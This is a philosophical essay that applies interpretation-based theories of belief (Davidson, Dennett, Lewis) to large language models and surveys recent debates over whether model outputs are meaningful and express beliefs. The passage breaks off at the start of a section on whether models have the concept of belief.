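# Do large language models have beliefs? Applying interpretation-based theories of belief

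## What interpretation-based theories of belief say

According to interpretation-based theories in the philosophy of mind, to have beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them. On these views, a person believes whatever the best account of their behaviour would attribute to them. The American philosophers Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis developed the best-known versions from the late 1960s onwards, mostly with human speakers in mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an awkward case for these theories. They produce fluent speech on almost any subject, and Davidson treated speech as the mark of a creature with beliefs. But the models acquired it without the senses and shared surroundings that Davidson assumed speakers have.

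### Propositional attitudes and interpretationism

Philosophers call beliefs, desires, hopes and fears *propositional attitudes*, meaning states directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example that believing there is eggplant for dinner is holding that proposition true, while desiring it is wanting it to be true. These attitudes matter because they explain what people do. Someone flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that the switch controls it, and neither the desire nor the belief explains her action without the other.

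*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to a largely rational agent explains its behaviour well. Some authors write "interpretivism" for the same thing. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, states it as a formula, which runs roughly as follows:

> x believes that p if and only if an Ideal Interpreter with the right information would attribute to x the belief that p.

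The Ideal Interpreter is an idealised human observer. Her starting information cannot include x's beliefs and desires, or the formula would be trivial. On its own, the formula means only that beliefs and attributions always match. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that some readers credit Davidson with the stronger claim that believing something consists only in being interpretable as believing it.

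Both versions reject the older view that a belief is an item inside the head and behaviour is only indirect evidence of it. On that view, an interpreter who had all the behavioural evidence could still be wrong, which interpretationists deny. They think the right evidence would settle whether a language model has beliefs, and most of the disagreement is about what kind of evidence that is.

### Radical interpretation

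In Davidson's account, called *radical interpretation*, the interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together, starting with no knowledge of any of them. Davidson adapted it from a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. O. Quine, in which a field linguist meets people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, and one of them calls out "Gavagai!"

The linguist starts with a list of sentences that the speaker holds true and the circumstances in which he holds them true. Davidson assumes that she can detect this attitude before she knows what any of the sentences mean, but Byrne doubts that Davidson is entitled to the assumption, since holding a sentence true is already a state of mind. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and the linguist knows neither. She doesn't know his desires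 either. A man who goes after the rabbit with a net may want to eat it or to keep it out of his vegetables, and what he is doing when he speaks also depends on what he hopes to bring about. A new guess about meaning, belief or desire forces new guesses about the other two, so nobody can settle the meanings first and turn to the mind afterwards. For desires, Davidson later borrowed a method from decision theory that starts from choices.

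How the linguist breaks into the circle is easiest to see in stages, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* lays them out. She notes that a speaker held "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, with a rabbit in plain view. After enough cases of this sort she generalises: these people hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. From that she infers the conditions under which the sentence is true:

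> "Gavagai!" is true when x says it at time t if and only if a rabbit is visible to x at t.

That last inference needs justification, because the speaker might take rabbits for something else, such as the ghosts of his ancestors. The *principle of charity* provides it by requiring an interpreter to treat the speaker as largely consistent and largely right about the world. To treat him as right about the world, she assumes that he believes what she would believe in his place. With his beliefs provisionally fixed, she can work out what his sentences mean. To treat him as consistent, she assumes that he reasons logically, which lets her identify his words for "and" or "not" from the pattern of sentences he accepts and rejects.

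In Davidson's view, the principle of charity is a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness to the speaker, because an interpreter who could find no consistency in a speaker would have nothing to interpret. She may withdraw any particular attribution when the evidence goes against it, but she has to keep the principle to go on interpreting.

A speaker can produce indefinitely many sentences, so the linguist has to divide them into words and find rules that derive each sentence's truth conditions from its parts. Davidson took the form of such a theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. Applied to German, it yields results like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". A critic can object that "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is also correct, since snow is white and grass is green. Davidson answers that these results are tested together. A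 theory that took "Schnee" to refer to grass would give wrong results for other sentences, such as "Das ist Schnee!" when Germans say it while pointing at snow.

At some point, the linguist's assumption that the speaker agrees with her starts to make him look foolish. For example, he says there is a rabbit when she can see that it is a hat. She can revise her view of what his words mean, or she can keep the meanings and attribute a false belief to him, which is often the better explanation. Davidson thought that this is where the notion of belief becomes useful. Ellis quotes him as saying, "Error is what gives belief its point." The linguist then keeps adjusting the beliefs and meanings to fit each other until her theory is stable.

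Two consequences of the method matter for language models. One is *holism*, which means that the evidence bears on the complete set of attributions together. Crediting someone with a belief about a tree involves crediting them with many others, such as that trees grow and do not fly. The other is *indeterminacy*, which means that several different interpretations fit all the evidence equally well. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what words mean. Davidson preferred to compare the interpretations to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which use different numbers to describe the same temperature. On this account, only the pattern that all the adequate interpretations share is real.

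Byrne describes someone walking alone in a forest who glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of it, and forgets it before the walk is over. The walker certainly believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who knew only her actual movements could never discover this belief. The interpreter would need to know what she would have said if she had met a rabbit hunter a minute later, and Byrne objects that no real interpreter has a stock of such knowledge. Language models are unusual here because an experimenter can restart one from exactly the same text as often as she likes and ask a different question each time.

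Ellis questions a more basic assumption. Davidson draws conclusions about the nature of belief from what a successful interpreter would have to do, which works only if minds can be interpreted. Ellis finds little argument for this assumption in Davidson's writings, and the little there is already presupposes it. So what interpretationism implies about language models depends on a view of the mind that many philosophers do not share.

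### Two arguments that belief needs language

Nothing so far restricts belief to creatures with language. A dog's behaviour can also be explained by what it wants and what it takes to be true. Davidson nevertheless argued that only a creature with language can have propositional attitudes, and he gave two main arguments for this.

One of them concerns detail. Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) discusses a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog stands under the oak, barking into the branches. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Nothing the dog does favours one of these descriptions of the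 tree over another.

Human beliefs are *fine-grained*, meaning that their content depends on how their object is described. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. *Can There be Thought Without Words?* (Couto, 2022) gives the example of a dog whose owner is President of the United States. The dog wags its tail when its owner comes home, but nobody would say it believes the President is in the White House. An interpreter can question a person, and someone who assents to "the cat is in the oak" but shrugs at "the cat is in the oldest tree" has shown which description their belief involves. Holism makes it harder still to attribute such a belief to a dog, because without speech the interpreter also can't tell whether the dog has the other beliefs about trees that a belief about a tree requires.

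The philosopher Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, finds this argument fallacious. Beliefs and sentences both have definite content, but it doesn't follow that beliefs need sentences unless only language can have definite content, which Davidson never shows. It is also doubtful that every human belief is so definite. And even if thought does require something like a language, it might be an internal code like the one the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed, which a creature could have without being able to speak. These are good objections to the claim that belief requires language, but they are weaker against the claim that language provides evidence of belief. Speech still lets us distinguish between beliefs that barking can't, and the case for attributing beliefs to language models requires only that.

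The other argument relies on the concept of belief. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson held that only those who can interpret someone else's speech can think at all. On Roskies's reconstruction, anything with propositional attitudes has beliefs, anything with beliefs has the concept of belief, and anything with the concept of belief has language. Davidson defended the second step, which is the surprising one, by arguing that beliefs can be mistaken, and that a creature that doesn't grasp the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be has only reactions, which are neither correct nor mistaken from its own point of view. He argued that a creature comes to grasp this difference by comparing its responses to an object with those of someone else responding to the same object, a process he called *triangulation*. This requires much more than producing sentences, because a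 believer has to understand other speakers as having views that could be wrong.

Couto argues that Davidson was sceptical about animal thought but never meant to deny it. On her reading, he held that attributing beliefs to a dog is useful for prediction, but that without speech nothing could show that the dog literally has them. Davidson was similarly reserved about machines. In the opening pages of "Rational Animals", he leaves open whether the way computers come into existence is the only thing that keeps them from being rational.

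### The reply from infants and animals

Roskies tests the second argument against experiments in developmental and comparative psychology. She first asks how much a "concept of belief" requires, and then whether the premises hold.

Suppose having the concept of belief requires fully understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. Psychologists test for this by asking a child where someone will look for a toy that was moved while that person was away. Children fail the classic versions of the test until about the age of four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would deny that they have beliefs. So it is possible to have beliefs without the concept of belief. Some later experiments, beginning with Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon in 2005, appear to show that infants understand false belief before they can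 talk. If that is right, the concept does not require language. One of Davidson's premises is therefore false whichever way psychologists settle the dispute.

On a weaker reading, it requires only a sense that the world can differ from what one expected. Davidson himself offered surprise as the sign of this. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys and apes, which never learn to talk, also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations.

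There are also intermediate readings of "concept of belief". Brian Hare and colleagues found that subordinate primates approached food in the presence of a dominant one only when the dominant one could not see the food, which suggests that they keep track of what others see. Roskies grants that nobody has compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs as such to one another, and that this ability may well need language. She concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning between premises, in which case his conclusion does not follow.

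A follower of Davidson could cite Couto, who notes that Davidson dropped the appeal to surprise in later papers and that his point was never about whether animals respond to mismatches. When young vervet monkeys give the wrong alarm call, adults appear to correct them, and their calls improve. To Davidson, this would show that a disposition changed, not that the monkey grasps that its call was incorrect. He compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. *No Speech, Never Mind!*, a paper on the dispute, says that students of animal behaviour attacked Davidson's conclusions without addressing his argument for them, and it offers counterexamples meant to address that argument directly.

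The experiments make it hard to maintain that every kind of belief requires speech, but they leave open the more modest claim that speech is the best evidence of finely specified belief. They also suggest a worry about language models that Davidson's argument does not. Roskies describes language as a recent addition to cognition, possibly layered on top of already powerful abilities to perceive, expect and act. If belief begins with those abilities, a system that has language but largely lacks them is a stranger case than either the infant or the dog.

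### What Dennett and Lewis count as evidence

Dennett drops the language requirement. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physical make-up, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. He called the last method the *intentional stance*. His early example was a chess computer, which is far too complicated for a player to predict from its circuits or code. A player does much better by supposing that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. By "True Believers", Dennett had come to hold that being reliably predictable in this way is "all there is to being a true believer", as quoted by Byrne.

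Byrne shows how different Dennett's interpreter is from Davidson's. Davidson's interpreter works from the sentences a speaker holds true, the circumstances in which they are uttered, and the speaker's other behaviour. Dennett's is an ideally attentive version of an ordinary onlooker, who may use any evidence people normally use, including blushes and blinks, and gives speech no special standing. Couto objects on Davidson's behalf that successful prediction justifies talk of beliefs only as a convenience, since the same talk helps with thermostats and heat-seeking missiles. Dennett holds in "True Believers" that once the prediction is reliable, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs.

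Lewis used the name "radical interpretation" for a different question. He imagined having all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his behaviour, surroundings, history and what goes on inside his head. He asked which beliefs, desires and meanings those facts fix, given that Karl is by and large rational and by and large believes what his evidence supports. He put the question as "How do the facts determine these facts?" Nobody has to be able to find the answer by observing Karl. Byrne therefore does not count Lewis as an interpretivist, though Lewis uses rationality and charity much as Davidson does.

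Byrne discusses a thought experiment by Christopher Peacocke that shows where this makes a difference. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain, using a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given any past history and any present stimulation. The body behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke thinks it has no propositional attitudes, but Byrne finds that debatable. Davidson and Dennett hold that an interpreter need not look inside the head, so they have no obvious way to deny that the body has beliefs. Lewis would at least allow the list as evidence.

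### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network: a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. The pieces are called tokens and are mostly words or fragments of words. In the first and longest phase of training, engineers run the network over trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and changes the weights slightly so as to make that token more probable. In symbols, training lowers the average over the whole collection of

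> −log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

The procedure favours whatever improves prediction, without reference to truth. Most texts describe the same fairly orderly world, so information about that world improves prediction a great deal. Davidson's remark about the bathtub seems to apply here, because each correction changes a disposition without conveying anything about having been wrong. Whether enough such corrections can still produce a grasp of error is a separate question, which also arises for children.

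At this stage, a network continues the documents it is given. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations, on ratings of its replies by people or other models, and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. This training changes the same weights and influences what the assistant asserts, what it refuses to do and what it says it prefers, so what an interpreter hears from the assistant partly reflects decisions by the company that made it.

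To produce a reply, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same question can get different answers even when nothing else has changed. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and conversations differ in their *context*, the input the network receives. The context includes instructions from the developer, the exchange so far, any documents the user has supplied and, for many current models, images or sound. The network keeps no trace of a conversation after it ends, unless software stores notes for later use or the developer trains on the record. Developers also connect models to tools. The model produces a request in a set format, such as a web search or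 a computer command, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context. A *language agent* is a model that works through many such steps with tools and some form of stored memory.

### The puzzle

These pieces fit together into an argument that starts well for the models and then turns.

1. A system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to a largely rational agent explains its behaviour well.
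2. Speech makes fine-grained beliefs attributable, because a speaker can accept one description of a thing and reject another.
3. Language models produce speech, including the fine distinctions that were beyond Malcolm's dog.
4. So, as far as speech goes, an interpreter can attribute fine-grained beliefs to language models.
5. But speech is good evidence of belief only when the interpreter can connect the speaker's sentences with things the speaker perceives, in a world that both of them share, and can work out the speaker's desires from reasonably stable choices.
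6. Language models may lack perception, a world shared with the interpreter, and stable choices.
7. So their speech may leave open what they believe and want, or they may have no beliefs and desires at all.

Premise 5, the one that comes from Davidson, is open to challenge. Dennett does not need it. On his view, if treating a model as a believer predicts what it will do, gaps in its perception matter only to the extent that they make those predictions less accurate. Lewis could accept that speech alone is weak evidence and look for more evidence in the network's weights. Premise 6 is a factual claim about particular systems, and one part of it can be false while another is true. It is less clearly true of a model that receives images from a camera and runs commands on a computer than of one that only continues text.

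## Evidence from speech: what fluent text lets an interpreter attribute

### One woman under two names

Malcolm's dog could not show which description of the tree it had in mind. With a language model, an interpreter can ask. Suppose she tells a model two things about people in her town: Edda Marsh wrote a crime novel called *The Salt Room*, and Joan Pell inspects accounts at the tax office. Marsh and Pell are the same woman, but the interpreter leaves that out. She asks three questions, restarting the model from the same text each time so that no answer can influence another. Then she adds that Joan Pell publishes as Edda Marsh, and asks all three again. A competent model would answer roughly like this:

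| Question | Before she adds the fact | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Has Edda Marsh written a novel? | Yes | Yes |
| Has Joan Pell written a novel? | Nothing suggests it | Yes, *The Salt Room* |
| Could the tax office pass on a letter to the author of *The Salt Room*? | There is no reason to think so | Yes, she works there |

At first, the model accepts that Marsh has written a novel but not that Pell has. An interpreter who attributed to the model a belief about the woman herself, under no particular description, could not predict both answers. If the interpreter instead attributes the belief that Edda Marsh wrote a novel, and no such belief about Joan Pell, she predicts both answers and how they change. The last question uses neither name, so the model can't answer it by repeating a sentence it has read. It has to combine what it accepts about the novel with what it accepts about the tax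 office, and holism requires beliefs to combine in this way.

Early models were often bad at such connections when the facts came from training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. It could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then fail to say who her son is, so it is unclear what it believed about her. They also found that models reversed a statement easily when it was in their context, as it is in the example of Marsh and Pell.

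Later work has treated the reversal curse as a problem with training. Golovneva and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), greatly reduced it by also training models on text in reverse order, with names left intact. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) improved results by adding to the training text inferences that a model could already draw when given the facts in context. People have a mild version of the same problem. Most of us are slow to recite the alphabet backwards, but nobody concludes from this that we don't know which letter comes before Q.

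### The library view

All this assumes the text is the model's own speech, which some people deny. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. The writer Ted Chiang compares prompting one to searching a library for passages close to the prompt and sampling what comes next. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea into a position they call *bibliotechnism*, which holds that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

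If that is right, the meaning of a model's text has to come from somewhere else. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. It also refers to him in printed copies of her book, and even in a photocopy made by accident when a page blew into a faulty machine. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's own word *basically* meaningful and the copies *derivatively* meaningful. They stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. So if models are like libraries, any meaning in their text must be derivative.

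Unlike photocopiers, though, language models produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how a new sentence could inherit its meaning, Lederman and Mahowald consider much simpler programs. One draws single words at random from a pile of human writing. Each word it prints is a copy of a meaningful word, but if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that is a fluke, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence. Another program replaces the name in a sentence with a different one. Given the same sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the sentence has inherited its structure as well as its words.

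They argue that the name-swapping program differs because it is causally sensitive to a general feature of its input. A rough test is whether the output has the feature exactly when the input does. For language models, they suggest that the feature is *intelligibility* rather than grammaticality, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. In the published version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper, a string of words is intelligible in a language if someone could understand it according to that language's conventions. Models that learn from intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model that learned from gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. New sentences can therefore inherit both the meanings of their words and the "glue" that holds the words together.

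This is a serious problem for anyone who infers belief directly from fluency, since a process with no mind could produce original, meaningful sentences. It is less of a problem for the Marsh and Pell example, where the evidence was how the answers to several questions fitted together.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald next look for text that could not have inherited its meaning in this way. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name, and give facts about the person under that name without revealing who it was. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", born in the 18th century, who wrote a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, played a critical role in the French Revolution, "became increasingly paranoid", was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction.

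"Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. The most famous pamphlet about the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who lived until 1836, but Robespierre fits the rest of the description better than anyone else. An interpreter following the principle of charity would attribute one mistake about Robespierre rather than several about Sieyès. Presumably no text in the training data uses "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that data.

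In Lederman and Mahowald's other case, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, invents names for its parts, and then describes the picture using those names. Here the model creates the things named as well as the names. Lederman and Mahowald did not run this test, but they expect models to pass it and ask what would follow if they did.

A defender of the library view could argue that someone else's intentions give the new name its reference. These might be the intentions of the people who rated the model's replies during training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without this training would do the task well enough for its names to refer too. The developers' intentions might matter in the way a thermometer maker's do. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading still means that temperature because the maker intended the numbers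 to work that way. But if two teams built the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything.

The user who asked for the invented name is another candidate, but Lederman and Mahowald think the reply would still refer to Robespierre if a random process happened to produce the same prompt. They find an appeal to the reader more promising, though a reader can understand a sentence in the sand just as well, and that sentence means nothing. Finally, a defender could accept their account of ordinary model text and deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. This position is easier to defend than they suggest, because a committed defender need not share the intuitions behind their replies about the two teams and the random prompt.

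Interpretationists can explain this more simply by saying that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. For Lederman and Mahowald, attributing a state explains behaviour well if the explanation is simple enough and predicts accurately enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. The hypothesis that an apple wants to reach the ground is simple, but it predicts less accurately than gravity does. Explaining why someone bought a coffee by describing her cells would be far too complicated for whatever accuracy it added. The hypothesis that the model intends to refer to Robespierre is simple, and it predicts how the model would answer questions nobody has asked yet, such as whether Starlight knew Danton.

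In the preprint, they add that this should influence people who are unsure about interpretationism. Let B be the claim that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and let I be interpretationism. Then

> P(B) = P(B | I) × P(I) + P(B | not I) × P(not I).

Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. Before seeing the new evidence, she gives B a probability of 0.4 if interpretationism is true and 0.1 if it is false, so her overall probability for B is 0.19. If the evidence raises the 0.4 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, her overall probability rises to 0.31. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the argument can make someone more confident in B without persuading her that interpretationism is true. The argument would fail if she took the same evidence as a reason to doubt interpretationism, on the grounds that a theory that attributes intentions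 to chatbots must be wrong.

The published version is more cautious. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists *may* hold that models have these attitudes, and they emphasise that on this view even very simple creatures can have them, and that neither consciousness nor intelligence is required.

One reply from GPT-4 is also weak evidence for an intention. An experimenter could get better evidence by cutting the reply off just after the words "Marion Starlight" and letting the model continue a hundred times. If nearly all the continuations described Robespierre, the intention would be a good explanation of the name. If some described Robespierre and others Marie Curie, the model would have chosen a person only while writing the description, and the name would have referred to nobody when it first appeared.

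### Starting from what ChatGPT does

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think such careful work with theories of meaning begins in the wrong place. They start from what any user can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you it is Paris. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and you reply that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and corrects itself.

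They then add connections between mental states. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and whatever it knows it also believes. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

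An interpretationist will recognise these connections as a form of holism. Cappelen and Dever argue that teachers set exams because correct answers are evidence of knowledge. If Claude correctly answers a question about the capital of Spain, they say, refusing to conclude that it knows the answer is special pleading unless there is a relevant difference between Claude and the students.

Cappelen and Dever spend most of their effort defending the starting point. They argue that a biologist can find frogs without a theory of what makes something a frog, and that we learn whether someone speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to them. They also put people's reliability at telling what has a mind at well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. They do not consider ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements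 back into questions, much of a counterexample, because people who talk to it for longer soon realize that it isn't a thinker.

Cappelen and Dever present all this as evidence of mental states, in the way that finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence that he is the murderer. That conclusion is reasonable even though an innocent man could be in the same position. Cappelen and Dever take no position on what mental states consist in, so their argument is also addressed to people who think that beliefs are items inside the head.

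The 99% figure offers little reassurance about our judgments of fluent machines. People achieved that record with other people, animals and furniture, and until recently almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person. A detector that simply responded to fluent conversation would have had the same record, but it would be useless for deciding whether a fluent machine has a mind. Cappelen and Dever discuss a version of this worry, in which we detect people and infer that they have minds. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But those creatures also talk, so the answer does not help with a machine whose main resemblance to us is that it talks.

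Cappelen and Dever also have to deal with conversations that go badly. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it replied that Dave Yeates had set it in 1975 by walking across the exposed seabed in about five hours. When they then asked whether such a crossing was possible, it said no, because the water was too deep. They warn against concluding from poor performance that there is no mind, since children also make things up and contradict themselves. That is a fair reply if behaviour is only evidence of mental states. Interpretationists need to be stricter, because on their view a speaker who was hardly ever consistent would have no beliefs. Current models are far more capable than ChatGPT 3.5, and one absurd exchange among many sensible ones would not prevent an interpreter from making sense of the rest.

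### Does a meaningful sentence need an intention behind it?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the most direct attack on the evidence from speech. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have none of the right kind. If a model's text has no meaning, an interpreter can't use it to work out what the model believes.

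Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners naturally think she is talking about that, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her words were about the animal because she intended them to be.

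Other cases seem to work the same way. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a 130 cm boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds. Someone who says there is something in the boot may mean a car's luggage compartment or a piece of footwear, depending on whether she is speaking British or Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise this to all words, arguing that any string of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which conventions she is following.

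The attitudes they have in mind need not be conscious or sophisticated. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sporting equipment, and her intention consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept led her to speak. They give several reasons why a language model can't have even attitudes this simple. It processes tokens, which often do not match meaningful words. It represents "bat" by the same list of numbers, or vector, whichever meaning the word has. Its training rewards it for predicting tokens, so if it has any intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens. And sampling can make it give contradictory answers to the same question.

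The point about "bat" applies only to the vector a token has when it enters the network. Each later layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so the vector for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The argument therefore can't rest on there being only one vector, though whether the later vectors amount to concepts is a question about the inside of the model. The claim about training is also weaker than it sounds. Cappelen and Dever complain that people often observe that a model predicts text and conclude that it *just* predicts text, without ruling out that it also does something else.

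Hattiangadi and Schoubye want to know whether a model has intentions before they accept that its words have meaning. A more basic interpretationist reply is that a radical interpreter doesn't have to establish either first. If a model reports that a bat is stuck in the window, an interpreter can ask whether it might bite. The answer "Possibly, so wear gloves" suggests that "bat" means the animal, and further questions can test that reading. Sita's case is still a difficulty because her listeners did misunderstand her, but they would have discovered their mistake by asking her the same question.

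Hattiangadi and Schoubye also offer an argument that does not depend on the details of tokens. They imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If texts in English* had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same output. They conclude, against Lederman and Mahowald, that models are sensitive to patterns that accompany intelligibility rather than to intelligibility itself.

 

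This doesn't show that the model has no intentions. The field linguist in Quine's example would face the same difficulty if she had only transcripts of what her speakers said. She can tell that "Gavagai!" concerns rabbits because she sees the rabbit when they say it. English* does show that text alone may not determine what a speaker's intentions are about, and so whether a model's names refer to things in the world depends on its connections with those things.

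### Are users only pretending?

If the outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text, which gives it an "ersatz" meaning. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) had already developed a detailed theory of this kind, limited to the chatbots of the time.

Mallory borrows from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who explains fiction as a game of make-believe with props. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is supposed to imagine a dagger, whatever the banana's grower intended. Similarly, when a chatbot prints "The film is on at eight", the user is supposed to imagine that someone has told her so. She can still learn when the film starts, because the text depends systematically on real information. Mallory compares this to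 using a pocket calculator. We "ask" it for a sum and trust its "answer" without supposing that it knows any arithmetic.

Mallory's main example is the secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum. She had watched him write the program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. Mallory thinks she was more likely absorbed in a fiction, like someone who cries at the theatre, and wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters. If she had really believed the program was a new intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off.

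This account of ELIZA is convincing, but Cappelen and Dever argue that it does not fit how people treat current chatbots. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back when asked whether refrigerators can be angry, but someone who says ChatGPT found the error in her code will, if challenged, point to the line it found. Players of make-believe also have some choice about what to pretend. Children can decide whether a broken stick is now a broken sword, but nobody chooses to pretend that a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" was a question about films. Finally, people get tired of pretending, yet they use chatbots all day.

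These observations show what users believe, and users could be wrong. Mallory's argument has a different weakness. He asks whether users are deluded or playing make-believe, and finds make-believe more plausible. He leaves out the possibility that users are right because he has already accepted, from standard theories of meaning, that chatbots have no relevant intentions. For an interpretationist, whether they have such intentions is the question at issue. We can drop the pretence about the calculator and predict it just as well from the rules of arithmetic. If nobody can predict a chatbot's answers nearly as well without attributing beliefs to it, then on Dennett's view the users' "pretence" is a correct interpretation.

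### Mrs Malaprop and the statistics of words

The Czech philosopher Petr Koťátko (2025) asks, in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* ("Structure, Intentions and Speech Automatisms"), how much an interpreter can understand without attributing intentions. He takes up an example from Davidson's later work. Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Davidson held that her words mean what she intends them to mean, whatever the dictionary says, provided her listeners understand her that way.

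Koťátko describes how a language model could respond to her helpfully using only word statistics. It assigns "derangement" and "epitaphs" an extremely low probability in a conversation about a poem. From the words that would be probable in those positions, it selects the ones most similar to what she said, and responds to "a nice arrangement of epithets" instead. It might then ask which epithet she especially likes. We would credit a human listener who did this with recognising her intention. One of the paper's reviewers reported that GPT-4.5 tended to go along with the speaker in such cases, while DeepSeek R1 tended to stick to the conventional meaning.

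Koťátko also describes a trick that Davidson's theory handles badly. Pavel says that Martial wrote splendid epigrams, and means it. But he knows that Karel confuses epigrams with epitaphs, and he hopes Karel will misunderstand and amuse the company. Pavel's remark has a definite meaning, although he intends Karel to miss it. Koťátko argues that a system could play the same trick if it had recorded how Karel uses the word and was set to seek approving reactions.

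Koťátko remains neutral on whether language models have intentions, but he questions the assumption that people always have them. He suggests that much human talk comes from similar automatic habits, in which one remark triggers the next because it has been well received before, and the speaker has no particular message in mind. If he is right, this counts against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since a polite remark that someone makes automatically is still a meaningful sentence of English.

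Koťátko's descriptions are thought experiments, and they show at most that a statistical explanation is possible. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, the better explanation is the one that is simpler and predicts more. Replacing improbable words with similar, probable ones accounts for Mrs Malaprop, but the trick on Karel needs a different procedure, and Marion Starlight would need another. Attributing beliefs and intentions accounts for all three. Koťátko probably hasn't avoided such attributions completely, either. A system that keeps track of what Karel takes a word to mean, and selects whatever remark will win approval, is close to what Dennett would call a system with beliefs and desires.

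### Do models have the concept of belief?

Davidson would not have accepted any amount of fluent speech as sufficient for belief, because he also required a believer to have the concept of belief, and so some grasp of error. Roskies's objections give good reason to doubt this requirement, but one can still ask whether language models would meet it.

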